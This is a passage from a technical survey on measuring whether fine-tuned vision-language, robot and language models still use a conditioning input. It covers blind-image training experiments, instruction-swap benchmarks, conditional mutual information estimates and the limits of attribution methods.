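When Xiang and colleagues trained models on black images, they tested them afterwards on real ones. Ye and colleagues varied the image at both stages. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 100 steps, three times for each kind of training input, with the part of the model that encodes images frozen. The base model scored 17.5 percent with real images, 9.0 with gray canvases and 6.8 with no image. Training changed those scores by the following amounts:

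| Change in accuracy (points) | Tested with real images | Tested with gray canvases | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with real images | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Trained with written captions | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Trained with no image | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Trained with gray canvases | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Training on gray canvases produced about half the gain of training on real images. Removing the test images eliminated almost all of the gain from gray canvases, so the model needed an image to show an improvement that it could not have learned from images. With the 7B model, gray canvases produced 78 percent of the gain from real images (95 percent interval 64 to 92), but this estimate rests on only one training run with gray canvases and one with real images.

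Blind training can still give the model practice at algebra, and better algebra may help only when a diagram supplies the numbers. Formatting can't explain all of the gain here either, because on the 497 of 601 questions where the scorer could already extract an answer from the base model, gray-canvas training still produced 51 percent of the full gain.

Removing the image from a finished model can show whether the model uses it, but not whether fine-tuning improved that use. To test for improvement, the tester has to train a second model without the condition and compare the two. The experiment also bears on how quickly a pathway disappears. The gray-canvas model trained for 100 steps in which using the image could not earn any reward, and it still used images when they were restored.

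The researchers measured pair accuracy on two skills: reading the value of a point marked with an arrow, and finding a named point before reading its coordinate. The base model scored 32.0 percent on marked points. Training with real images raised that by 14.3 percentage points, and training with gray canvases raised it by 13.8. On named points, the base model scored 45.5 percent. Real images raised that by 1.8 percentage points, and gray canvases lowered it by 2.8. Most of the benchmark gain therefore came with little or no improvement in finding named points.

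That skill got worse in two longer runs of 400 steps, even with real images throughout. Pair accuracy on named points rose slightly at first, then fell to 40.7 and 41.3 percent, more than four points below the base model. Geometry3K accuracy rose from 17.5 percent to 43.6 and 45.3 percent in the same runs, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the loss. These runs also differed from the shorter ones in their training data and reward, and they allowed the image encoder to change, so it is unclear which difference caused the loss.

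Each of the three short runs on gray canvases lost between 45 and 51 named-point pairs that the base model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. Where all three runs got the same image wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 39 cases out of 40, often 1 where the right answer was −1. If the pathway were decaying at random, the errors should be more scattered. A shared tendency that overrides the image would produce this pattern. But the pattern could also arise because all three runs began from the same base model, and the answers it was least sure of would be the first to change. Swapping images can't distinguish between these explanations.

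### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues then built training problems that a model cannot solve from the question alone. As in the K8 example, the question describes a point without naming it, so the model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate, a skill they call *discovery*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots of 8 and 12 points and tested it on new plots of 20. This time they counted accuracy image by image. It rose from 42.5 percent to 74.0 after 30 training steps and 87.5 after 100. Accuracy was zero when they replaced the test images with gray canvases.

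A control that was trained on gray canvases for 30 steps and then given real images got slightly worse, by 3.3 points on average over four runs, while training with real images produced a gain of 32.1 points. On its own, this comparison is weaker than it looks because the control received almost no reward for correct answers, so it had very little to learn from, with or without images.

Another control deals with that problem by keeping the real images but adding a written caption of each to the training prompt, which made many of the answers available as text. By step 30, this model answered 97 to 99 percent of its training prompts correctly, about as many as the model without captions. When tested on images alone, it had gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the model without captions over the same three seeds. With the caption included in x, the image added less information about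 the answer.

Training on the constructed problems alone for 30 steps lowered accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions to 41.9 percent, from 50.9 percent for the untrained model. When constructed problems made up one-third of the mixture, accuracy was 51.9 percent and the model still made more than 80 percent of the gain in discovery. Each mixture was run only once. All the discovery problems are plots of labelled points, so it is unclear how well this would work with photographs.

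### New instructions in familiar scenes

For robots, the swap is a new instruction in a familiar scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a benchmark of this kind called LIBERO-CF. They kept the scene layouts of LIBERO and gave the robot a different task that was possible in the same scene. They recorded whether it touched the requested object and finished the requested task, and also whether it touched the object or finished the task that went with that scene in training. These are the averages over four groups of tasks:

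| Model | Touched the requested object (%) | Touched the training object (%) | Finished the requested task (%) | Finished the training task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

With their usual instructions, the three models complete 94 to 97 percent of LIBERO tasks. Recording both objects makes the failures much easier to interpret. When OpenVLA-OFT got an unfamiliar request, it competently carried out the old task.

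A robot might also fail because it never learned the new movement or doesn't recognise the new object. To separate these causes from the influence of the old task, Fang and colleagues removed the training object from one group of scenes and repeated the same instructions. The rate of touching the requested object rose from 6.8 to 31.9 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, from 70.9 to 92.7 percent for π0, and from 39.3 to 68.5 percent for π0.5. Some of the rise may have occurred because there were fewer objects to touch. Still, we would expect such a rise if the training object had been overriding the instruction.

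A second experiment supports this for π0.5. The researchers ran each policy with and without the instruction, took the difference between the two predicted movements, and exaggerated it:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the normal movement, and a larger value strengthens whatever the instruction contributes, without any training. Increasing ω raised π0.5's rate of touching the requested object from 30.8 to 40.5 percent, so the instruction must often have shifted the movement in the right direction. The rate rose only from 28.8 to 31.9 percent for π0 and from 4.7 to 5.8 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Either the instruction contributes very little in those two models, or the movement they predict without one is a poor baseline.

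The no-instruction baseline may be misleading for π0. When Fang and colleagues deleted the instructions from ordinary LIBERO tasks, average success fell from 94.2 to 18.5 percent for π0, but only from 96.9 to 51.7 percent for π0.5. By that test, π0 depends far more on language, but the two models touched the requested object about equally often after a swap. On the long tasks, π0 finished the training task 15.6 percent of the time with no instruction and 63.1 percent of the time with an instruction to do something else. The task sets are not identical, but an empty instruction seems to disrupt π0 in a way that a wrong one doesn't. Later work has combined such swaps with study of the policies' internals.

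### When the output does not change

Removing the instruction barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in LIBERO Object, which went from 98.4 to 98.2 percent. In LIBERO Goal, where the task can't be inferred from the scene, the same model's success rate fell from 97.9 to 10.0 percent. A tester who had only the Object result might have wrongly concluded that the model no longer used the instruction.

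Likewise, if the wording of real questions reveals the audience, deleting the medical assistant's tag may change little, even if the assistant can use the tag well. The tester needs questions whose wording fits either audience. Questions whose wording contradicts the tag are also useful, because they show which of the two the assistant follows when they conflict. If it follows the tag on neutral questions and the wording on contradictory ones, it can still use the tag, but other evidence can override it.

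A null result can also come from too few answers. Suppose the tester compares the rates of technical answers under the two tags, p₁ and p₂, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent answers needed under each tag is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. For the reward-trained assistant, p₁ is 0.12 and p₂ is 0.08:

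n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 ≈ 880

With 450 answers per tag, the tester has only an even chance of finding the gap significant. With 100 per tag, the chance is about one in six. Ten answers per tag would be enough to detect the base model's gap, from 0.90 to 0.10. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 0.11 from 0.09 takes about 3,500 answers per tag, unless the tester can score likelihoods directly.

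The answers should also come from many questions, because 880 answers to one question about chest pain show the tag's effect only on that question. Asking the same questions under both tags helps, because differences between the questions then largely cancel.

A tester who finds no significant difference should still report the largest difference consistent with the data. Ye and colleagues did this for the small change on named points after training with real images. They had decided in advance to treat any change within 5 points of zero as no change, and the 90 percent interval, from −0.3 to +4.0 points, fell inside that range. For the medical assistant, suppose 880 answers per tag give the same rate, about 10 percent, for both audiences. The 90 percent interval then extends about 2.4 points either side of zero, which rules out a gap of 5 points but not one of 2.

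## How many bits of the output depend on the condition?

Counting answers is slow when the effect is small. If the developer exposes output probabilities, a tester can calculate CMI directly, and for short answers there is no sampling error. For one question x, the tester asks it under each condition, records p(y | x, c), and averages these probabilities, weighting each condition by how often it occurs. The result is called the mixture:

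m(y | x) = Σ p(c) p(y | x, c)

The tester then measures how far each condition's probabilities lie from the mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and averages again:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / m(y)]

I(y; c | x) = Σ p(c) KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ m(y | x))

For the base medical assistant, with equally frequent tags, the mixture gives a technical answer a probability of 0.50. The clinician tag's divergence from it is:

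0.90 log₂(0.90 / 0.50) + 0.10 log₂(0.10 / 0.50) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531

The patient tag gives the same figure by symmetry, so the CMI is 0.53 bits. After reward training, the mixture is 0.10, the two divergences are 0.0030 and 0.0034, and the CMI is 0.003 bits. The gap between the tags shrank by a factor of 20, from 80 points to 4, but the CMI shrank by a factor of more than 100, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small. A tester should also report the probabilities, since a CMI of 0.003 bits can make a modest effect look like none.

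With many questions, the tester computes the CMI for each one and averages the results, because pooling the answers first can hide the effect. If the clinician tag made the answers to half the questions more technical and the answers to the other half plainer by the same amount, the pooled rates would be the same under both tags.

Fixing x also keeps the condition's contribution apart from everything else that the input reveals about the output:

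I(y; x, c) = I(y; x) + I(y; c | x)

The left side can be large while the last term is zero. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to explain a shortcut in a network that predicts whether a language model will solve a problem. The network's inputs are the problem and a record of the language model's past successes. Because the record alone predicts the outcome fairly well, training can lower the loss without the network using the problem.

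### The tester's choice of conditions

Suppose only 5 percent of prompts come from clinicians and the base assistant stays exactly as it was. The mixture is now 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14. The clinician tag's divergence from it is 2.11 bits and the patient tag's is 0.010 bits, so the CMI is:

0.05 × 2.11 + 0.95 × 0.010 ≈ 0.12 bits

If a team measured 0.53 bits on a balanced test set before fine-tuning and 0.12 bits on live traffic afterwards, it would report a loss of nearly four-fifths even though the model had not changed. Dividing each figure by the entropy of the tag, which is 1 bit for the even split and 0.29 bits for the uneven split in live traffic, narrows the difference but still gives ratios of 0.53 and 0.40.

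A CMI figure therefore means little without the distribution of conditions used to compute it. Weighting conditions by real traffic measures how much the tag affects the answers people currently receive. Using a balanced distribution, with tags assigned to questions at random, measures how well the model can use the condition, which is what matters when testing for a lost pathway. The assignment must be random because CMI cannot exceed H(c | x), so if the questions reveal their tags, CMI will be low however well the model uses them.

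### Long answers

A long answer has too many possible versions to sum over, so the tester samples. The tester draws a condition, lets the model write an answer, and scores that same text under every condition. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so log-probabilities add. With two conditions, c (the one that produced the answer) and c′, let L be the sum of the token log-ratios:

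L = Σ log₂ [p(y_t | x, c, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, c′, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. If the two conditions are equally frequent, the answer contributes:

log₂ [p(y | x, c) / m(y | x)] = 1 − log₂(1 + 2^(−L))

The estimate is the average contribution over many sampled answers. Suppose the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer is on average 0.02 bits higher under the right tag than under the wrong one. Then L is 4 and the answer contributes 0.91 bits. A full answer can therefore almost identify the tag even when the difference in any one word is far too small to notice. A single answer can also contribute a negative amount (−0.58 bits if L is −1), although the true average is never negative.

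The mixture averages the two tags' probabilities for whole answers, so the weights on their next-token probabilities must change as the answer unfolds. Once the first half of an answer has turned out technical, "clinician" is the more likely tag, and its next-token probabilities should get more weight. An easy mistake is to keep the weights at 50–50 at every position, which counts the same information repeatedly. In the example, this would add about 0.005 bits per token, or about 5 bits over a 1,000-token answer, even though a choice between two tags carries at most 1 bit.

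With the correct weights, the tester can also reduce noise by computing the full divergence at each position instead of only the log-ratio of the sampled token. This is possible because the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The estimate has the same expected value but converges with fewer samples.

CMI over the full text counts every difference, including trivial ones. An assistant that opened with "For clinicians:" or "For patients:" and then wrote the same thing for both would score 1 bit. Sorting the answers into technical and plain before computing CMI avoids this, but misses any effect the categories don't capture. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) takes the narrower approach, measuring the mutual information between features of the context, such as the gender of an earlier pronoun, and the pronoun the model then produces.

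When the condition is an image or a document, the tester can't average over all the possibilities and has to average over a sample of K instead. If the sample includes the condition that produced the answer, the estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits and tends to be too low. If it leaves that condition out, the estimate tends to be too high. Computing it both ways gives a range, but with 16 images the lower end can't exceed 4 bits.

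### Why deleting the condition gives the wrong baseline

Deleting the tag and running the model on the bare question takes less computation, but it doesn't give the mixture. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) explain why in *How You Begin is How You Reason*. They train a set of prefixes, learned vectors placed in front of a maths problem, to make an otherwise frozen language model reason in different ways. To stop the prefixes from becoming redundant, they reward high mutual information between the prefix and the response. Mutual information depends on the probability of a response averaged over all the prefixes, and running the model once with no prefix doesn't produce that average. It measures the effect of having a prefix at all, not the difference between one prefix and another.

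The size of the error has an exact form. If q is the model's output distribution with the condition deleted, then:

Σ p(c) KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ q) = I(y; c | x) + KL(m ‖ q)

The last term is never negative, so the shortcut can only overstate the CMI. Suppose an assistant writes technically 10 percent of the time under either tag, and 50 percent of the time when the tag line is missing. Its true CMI is zero. Measured against the bare question, it scores 0.53 bits, the same as the working base assistant scores against its true mixture, so the tester would miss the failure they are looking for.

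### Susceptibility to context

In the best-known use of CMI on language models, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, 2024) put a sentence such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured how the model's answer changed. They call the divergence caused by one context its *persuasion score*, and the average over contexts the question's *susceptibility*. Susceptibility is I(y; c | x) for that question, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

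The experiment covered 122 kinds of fact from YAGO, a database of facts about people and places, with 50 real and 50 invented entities and 600 contexts for each kind. It tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using only their next-token probabilities. Contexts that named the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than others for 95 to 100 percent of open questions, depending on the model. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions, which is consistent with the idea that models are harder to sway when their prior knowledge is stronger.

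The score is only weakly linked to changes a user would notice. On 59 percent of open questions, but only 34 percent of yes-or-no questions, contexts that got the model to give the answer they suggested had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. Du and colleagues also warn that next-token probabilities are a noisy signal when two answers begin with the same token, and that the scores depend on which contexts they sampled.

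Each entity was named in only 6 of the 600 contexts. A model that followed those six perfectly and was unaffected by the rest could not have a susceptibility above 0.07 nats, because the relevant contexts are too rare to carry more information. A high susceptibility in this set-up must therefore come mostly from contexts that don't name the entity.

The same problem affects a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, used smaller samples in which about 3 percent of the contexts named the entity:

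| Mean susceptibility | Open questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, base | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, chat | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, base | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, instruct | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning raises susceptibility, which they connect to instruction-tuned models being better at integrating information from the context. But the yes-or-no scores rose in one family and fell in the other. On open questions, the relevant contexts could account for at most about 0.18 nats, so well over half of each score reflects how easily an irrelevant sentence sways the model. These figures can't show whether tuning made the models better at using a document, and they don't contradict the decline in document use that Goyal and colleagues found.

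The paper's main contribution is a faster method, *Fisher susceptibility*, which measures how sharply the output probabilities respond to tiny changes in the question's input vectors and needs no contexts. For LLaMA-3-8B, it cut the time for 48,800 questions from 10 hours to 20 minutes. Its scores for individual questions agreed moderately with the sampled scores in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, with a correlation of 0.51 on open questions and 0.38 on yes-or-no ones. The derivation takes the bare question as its reference and assumes that each context is a small, random change to it. Liu and colleagues say this assumption has no theoretical motivation. An audience tag doesn't need the faster method, because comparing two tags takes only two runs of the model. The method also can't separate the effect of "clinician" from that of any other change to the prompt.

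Other follow-up work suggests that a model with a low score may still be able to use its context. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that in fine-tuned models, a single direction in one layer's activations controls whether the model answers from the context or from memory. The same direction worked in related models without that fine-tuning.

### Scoring a fixed answer under another condition

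A tester can also keep the answer fixed and change only the text before it. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model that plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier. Each role reasons privately and then makes a public statement. In one version, an attention mask stops each role from reading the other's private reasoning. The test was meant to show whether one role's private reasoning still influenced the other.

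Lorup began with simpler tests, first counting the four-word sequences that the two roles shared. Even after excluding text that both roles were allowed to see, the overlap was 64 percent without the mask and 54 percent with it, because two roles working on the same problem write the same equations. Lorup then planted *canaries*, random strings or absurd claims, in the private text, but the other role never repeated them, with or without the mask.

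The likelihood test replaces the private text with private text from another problem, keeps the public statement and the other role's response unchanged, and measures how much less probable that response becomes. It detected an influence in 54.4 percent of cases without the mask and 13.6 percent with it. A model can therefore be affected by text it never repeats, which a test of visible output would miss.

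Lorup defines the reported percentages as the share of cases with any positive shift, however small. By that definition, unrelated text that nudged the likelihood up or down at random would score about 50 percent without any meaningful influence. The reported numbers fit a stricter cut-off better. In the verifier-to-proposer direction, the rate was 2.0 percent and the mean shift was 0.011 nats per token, so under the stated definition the few positive cases would have to average at least 0.55. A later run that counted only shifts above 0.05 gave a rate of 2.3 percent and the same mean. The mean shifts are safer to compare than the percentages. The mean was 0.068 nats per token without the mask and 0.022 with it, a factor of three.

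Replacement text of a different length also caused a problem because it shifts every later token, which can alter the likelihood even if the model can't read the replaced text. With lengths matched, the rate in the masked model was 25.3 percent from proposer to verifier and 2.0 percent in the other direction. The pattern held in three versions of the model, over 13,734 comparisons. Lorup traces the remaining influence to the public statement, whose hidden activations still depend on the private text even though its words are fixed. All three versions come from one training lineage, so the rates may differ in other models.

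For the medical assistant, a tester would take an answer written for a clinician and score it again with "patient" in the prompt, using tags with the same number of tokens. The drop in the whole answer's log-probability, averaged over answers, is the KL divergence between the two conditions. It differs from CMI because it compares one tag with the other rather than with the mixture, and it can exceed 1 bit. It is 2.54 bits for the base assistant and about 0.014 bits after reward training.

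*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) scores deletions similarly, removing one prompt word at a time and measuring the shift in the log-probability of the whole response. This needs far fewer runs than testing every generated word against every earlier one, but it has the same drawbacks as other deletion tests.

Fixed answers have a further use after fine-tuning. The tester can give the new model technical answers that it would now rarely write and check whether the tag still changes their probability. The following invented cases, with equally frequent tags, show why this matters:

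| Assistant | Technical for clinicians | Technical for patients | CMI (bits) | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 4.4 |
| Pushed toward plain answers by a reward that ignores the tag | 0.12 | 0.0017 | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| After reward training | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.45 |
| Tags reversed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | −4.4 |

In the second row, the pathway is overridden and the log-odds gap is unchanged, but the CMI has fallen by almost nine-tenths. The CMI alone would suggest that the pathway was mostly lost. The log-odds gap doesn't detect every kind of overriding, though, because a fixed habit that decides 95 percent of the answers could also produce the third row.

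### When only the text is available

Without output probabilities, a tester can train a classifier to guess the condition from the question and the answer. If q(c | x, y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true condition, then:

I(y; c | x) ≥ H(c | x) + average of log₂ q(c | x, y)

The shortfall is the divergence between the classifier's guesses and the best possible ones. Xu, Chen and Chen use this bound as their training reward, with equally frequent prefixes. Their classifier reads the response without its prefix, which would reveal the answer. On the base assistant's answers, an ideal classifier would identify the right tag 90 percent of the time and recover the full 0.53 bits. After reward training, an ideal classifier would be right only 52 percent of the time.

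The classifier's score has to come from answers it didn't train on, because memorised examples would inflate it. A low score may mean that the answers carry no trace of the tag or that the classifier is too weak to find it. Running the same procedure on the base model's answers helps, because a classifier that fails there can't support any conclusion about the fine-tuned model.

Neural estimators extend the idea to conditions that don't form a short list. A common kind trains a network to pick, from K candidates, the condition that produced an answer, and converts its success into bits. As with sampled mixtures, the result can't exceed log₂ K. For CMI, all the candidates must be plausible for the same x. Otherwise the network can succeed by matching answers to questions, and the estimate will include information unrelated to the condition.

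A better estimator can't entirely avoid this kind of ceiling. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can't be much larger than the logarithm of the number of samples. Certifying 20 bits would take on the order of 2²⁰ samples, about a million. The limit hardly matters for a two-valued tag, but for an image or a long document, a measured value of a few bits may reflect the sample size more than the model.

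Deciding whether CMI is above zero can be just as hard. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020), Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters showed this for tests of whether y depends on c once a continuous x is known. If such a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5 percent for every distribution without that dependence, it can't detect any real dependence more than 5 percent of the time. This is because x may carry information about c in details too fine for the test to account for. Logged conversations raise a similar difficulty, since almost every question occurs only once and clinicians word theirs differently from patients.

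The result applies to data in which the tester didn't assign the tags. If the tester assigns them by coin flip, the question can't predict them. Shuffling the tags and recomputing the score many times then shows how large the score would be by chance, so even a crude classifier gives a valid test.

### Rare conditions and wrong responses

If 1 prompt in 1,000 carries a tag saying that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the tag's entropy is 0.011 bits. An assistant that stopped using the tag would therefore lose at most 0.011 bits of CMI on real traffic, a drop easily mistaken for noise. Balancing the conditions solves this for two tags but works less well for 50, because each tag then makes up only 2 percent of the average. Reporting the divergence separately for each condition, or for each pair that should differ, makes a dangerous loss visible even when the average is good.

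CMI also gives full credit for a wrong response to the condition, as the reversed assistant in the table shows. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, raise the same objection to the persuasion score and propose one with a direction. The tester specifies a target distribution σ, and the score is how much closer the context brings the model's answers to it:

score = W(p(y | x), σ) − W(p(y | x, c), σ)

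W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The tester sets the distance between each pair of outputs, so a film rating of 7 can count as nearer to a target of 9 than a rating of 3 does. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the probability of the right answer. In a test on 500 questions about official languages, some contexts scored highly even though the model's top answer didn't match the context, so the score picks up partial effects that a count of changed answers would miss.

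The reference p(y | x) again uses the bare question. For the medical assistant, a tester could instead use the question with the other tag, with technical answers as the target for clinicians. The base model would score 0.80, the reward-trained model 0.04 and the reversed model −0.80. Unlike CMI, this score requires someone to decide the right response to each condition.

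## Can attribution methods show that the condition is used?

Attribution methods take a single output and divide the credit for it among the parts of the input, whereas CMI averages over many answers. If the medical assistant gives a technical answer to a question about chest pain, an attribution method scores every word in the prompt, and the tester can see how much of the credit goes to the "clinician" tag. But the methods define credit in different ways, and a high score doesn't always mean that changing the tag would change the answer.

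### Four ways to divide the credit

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. A common way to score a token is to multiply each of its numbers by that number's gradient and add up the products. One backward pass through the network is enough to score every token in the prompt.

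Gradients can miss an input that matters if the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(z) = 1 − max(0, 1 − z). The output rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 and then stays there. At z = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes nothing to z even though the output depends only on z.

Their solution, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input z′ to the actual input z:

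IG_i = (z_i − z′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(z′ + α(z − z′)) / ∂z_i dα

F is the output being explained, and z holds all the input numbers, from both x and c. The baseline z′ is meant to carry no information, so it is usually a black image or, for text, all zeros. The scores add up to F(z) − F(z′), a property called *completeness*.

Completeness suggests that the same question with the other tag is a better baseline for testing a condition. The question's numbers are then identical in z and z′, so they get no attribution, and the attributions of the tag's tokens sum to F(x, c) − F(x, c′), the effect of swapping the tag. For a one-word tag, attribution adds nothing to the swap test, but for a longer condition it shows which words account for the difference.

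To compute *Shapley values*, testers start from the baseline and restore the parts of the input one at a time, recording how much each changes the output. A part's value is its average effect over every possible order. With n parts there are n! orders, so testers usually sample some of them or group the parts. Grouping the input into two parts, the tag and the question, leaves two orders and four inputs to run.

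*Attention weights* are the easiest attribution to obtain because the model computes them anyway. A tester can average the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the tag. But if fine-tuning has made "clinician" and "patient" produce the same activations, the answer's tokens can attend heavily to the tag without receiving any information about which word it contained.

### When either cue is enough

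Suppose that clinical wording and the "clinician" tag each lead the model to write technically. Let x = 1 when the wording is clinical, c = 1 when the tag says "clinician", and 0 mean that the cue is missing. The output is:

f(x, c) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − c)

With both cues present, the output is 1. Removing c leaves it at 1, because x is enough. The gradient for c is 1 − x, which is also zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero for both cues, gives a different answer. Both inputs rise together along the line, so:

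IG_c = ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 1/2

The Shapley value is also 1/2, because c adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second.

A disagreement like this suggests the condition may be redundant on this prompt rather than lost. The tester can check by repeating the removal on a question with neutral wording. In that case, x = 0, and removing the tag changes the output from 1 to 0.

The score of 1/2 isn't enough to establish redundancy, though, as two other rules show:

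| Rule | Output with both cues | Output without c | Gradient for c | Integrated gradients and Shapley value for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough: 1 − (1 − x)(1 − c) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both cues are needed: xc | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one cue is needed: x + c − 2xc | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, c gets the same credit, although removing it has no effect on the output in one row and changes it completely in the other. In the last row, c gets no credit, although removing it reverses the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values average the effect of c over different amounts of x, and in the last row the positive and negative effects cancel. The gradient matches the effect of removing c in all three rows only because each rule is linear in c.

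### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem applies to every method that is both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

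Suppose a tester wants to know whether small changes in a feature affect the output, and has only that feature's score to go on. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. In the worst case over possible models:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Attribution methods that compare an input with a baseline can do no better than a coin flip at showing how a model responds to a feature. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function between there and the baseline to give the score any chosen value. Two models that respond to the feature in opposite ways can therefore get the same score. The proof requires only that the models can represent piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can.

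Attribution methods might do better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to test them. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image features were single pixels, which are much finer units than the words or objects testers usually care about.

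The other tag can still serve as a baseline, because the theorem concerns only changes too small to reach the baseline, and swapping the tags reaches it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when features are continuous. In one of their examples, detecting a small effect of ten features with over 90 percent sensitivity takes roughly 20,000.

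*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, as they are when x nearly determines c. Equally accurate models can then rely on different features, so two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds might give the tag very different scores, and both scores could be correct. A tester should compare several runs before concluding that the reward caused a drop in the tag's score.

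### Highlighting a tag that the model ignores

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed, so they would be useless for finding out what fine-tuning did.

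Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when their signs were included. A comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version should therefore use the signed scores, since the heat maps may look alike even when the scores differ.

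Later papers questioned how much these checks can establish. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a near-zero correlation for integrated gradients, but suggested that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier. A method that passes these checks depends on the weights in some way, but its scores can still be wrong.

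A later experiment is closer to the problem of a lost condition, because the researchers knew which models used the feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs. For some of the models, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of one class. They counted a model as reliant on the tag if adding it to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as normal if a added signal moved fewer than 10 percent. They then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical:

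| Images and method | Models that relied on the tag | Models that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays, gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Some of the resemblance may come from large blank areas that the maps share, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. The small differences between the columns are more worrying. On the dog photographs, gradient maps looked slightly more like the ideal when the model ignored the tag than when it used it. A tester who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the model used it.

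The paper's main conclusion concerns shortcuts that the tester doesn't know about, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect those after all. That dispute matters less here because the tester knows the condition. However, in the 200-person user study by Adebayo and colleagues, even participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the faulty models when they used gradient-based maps.

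### The dispute over attention

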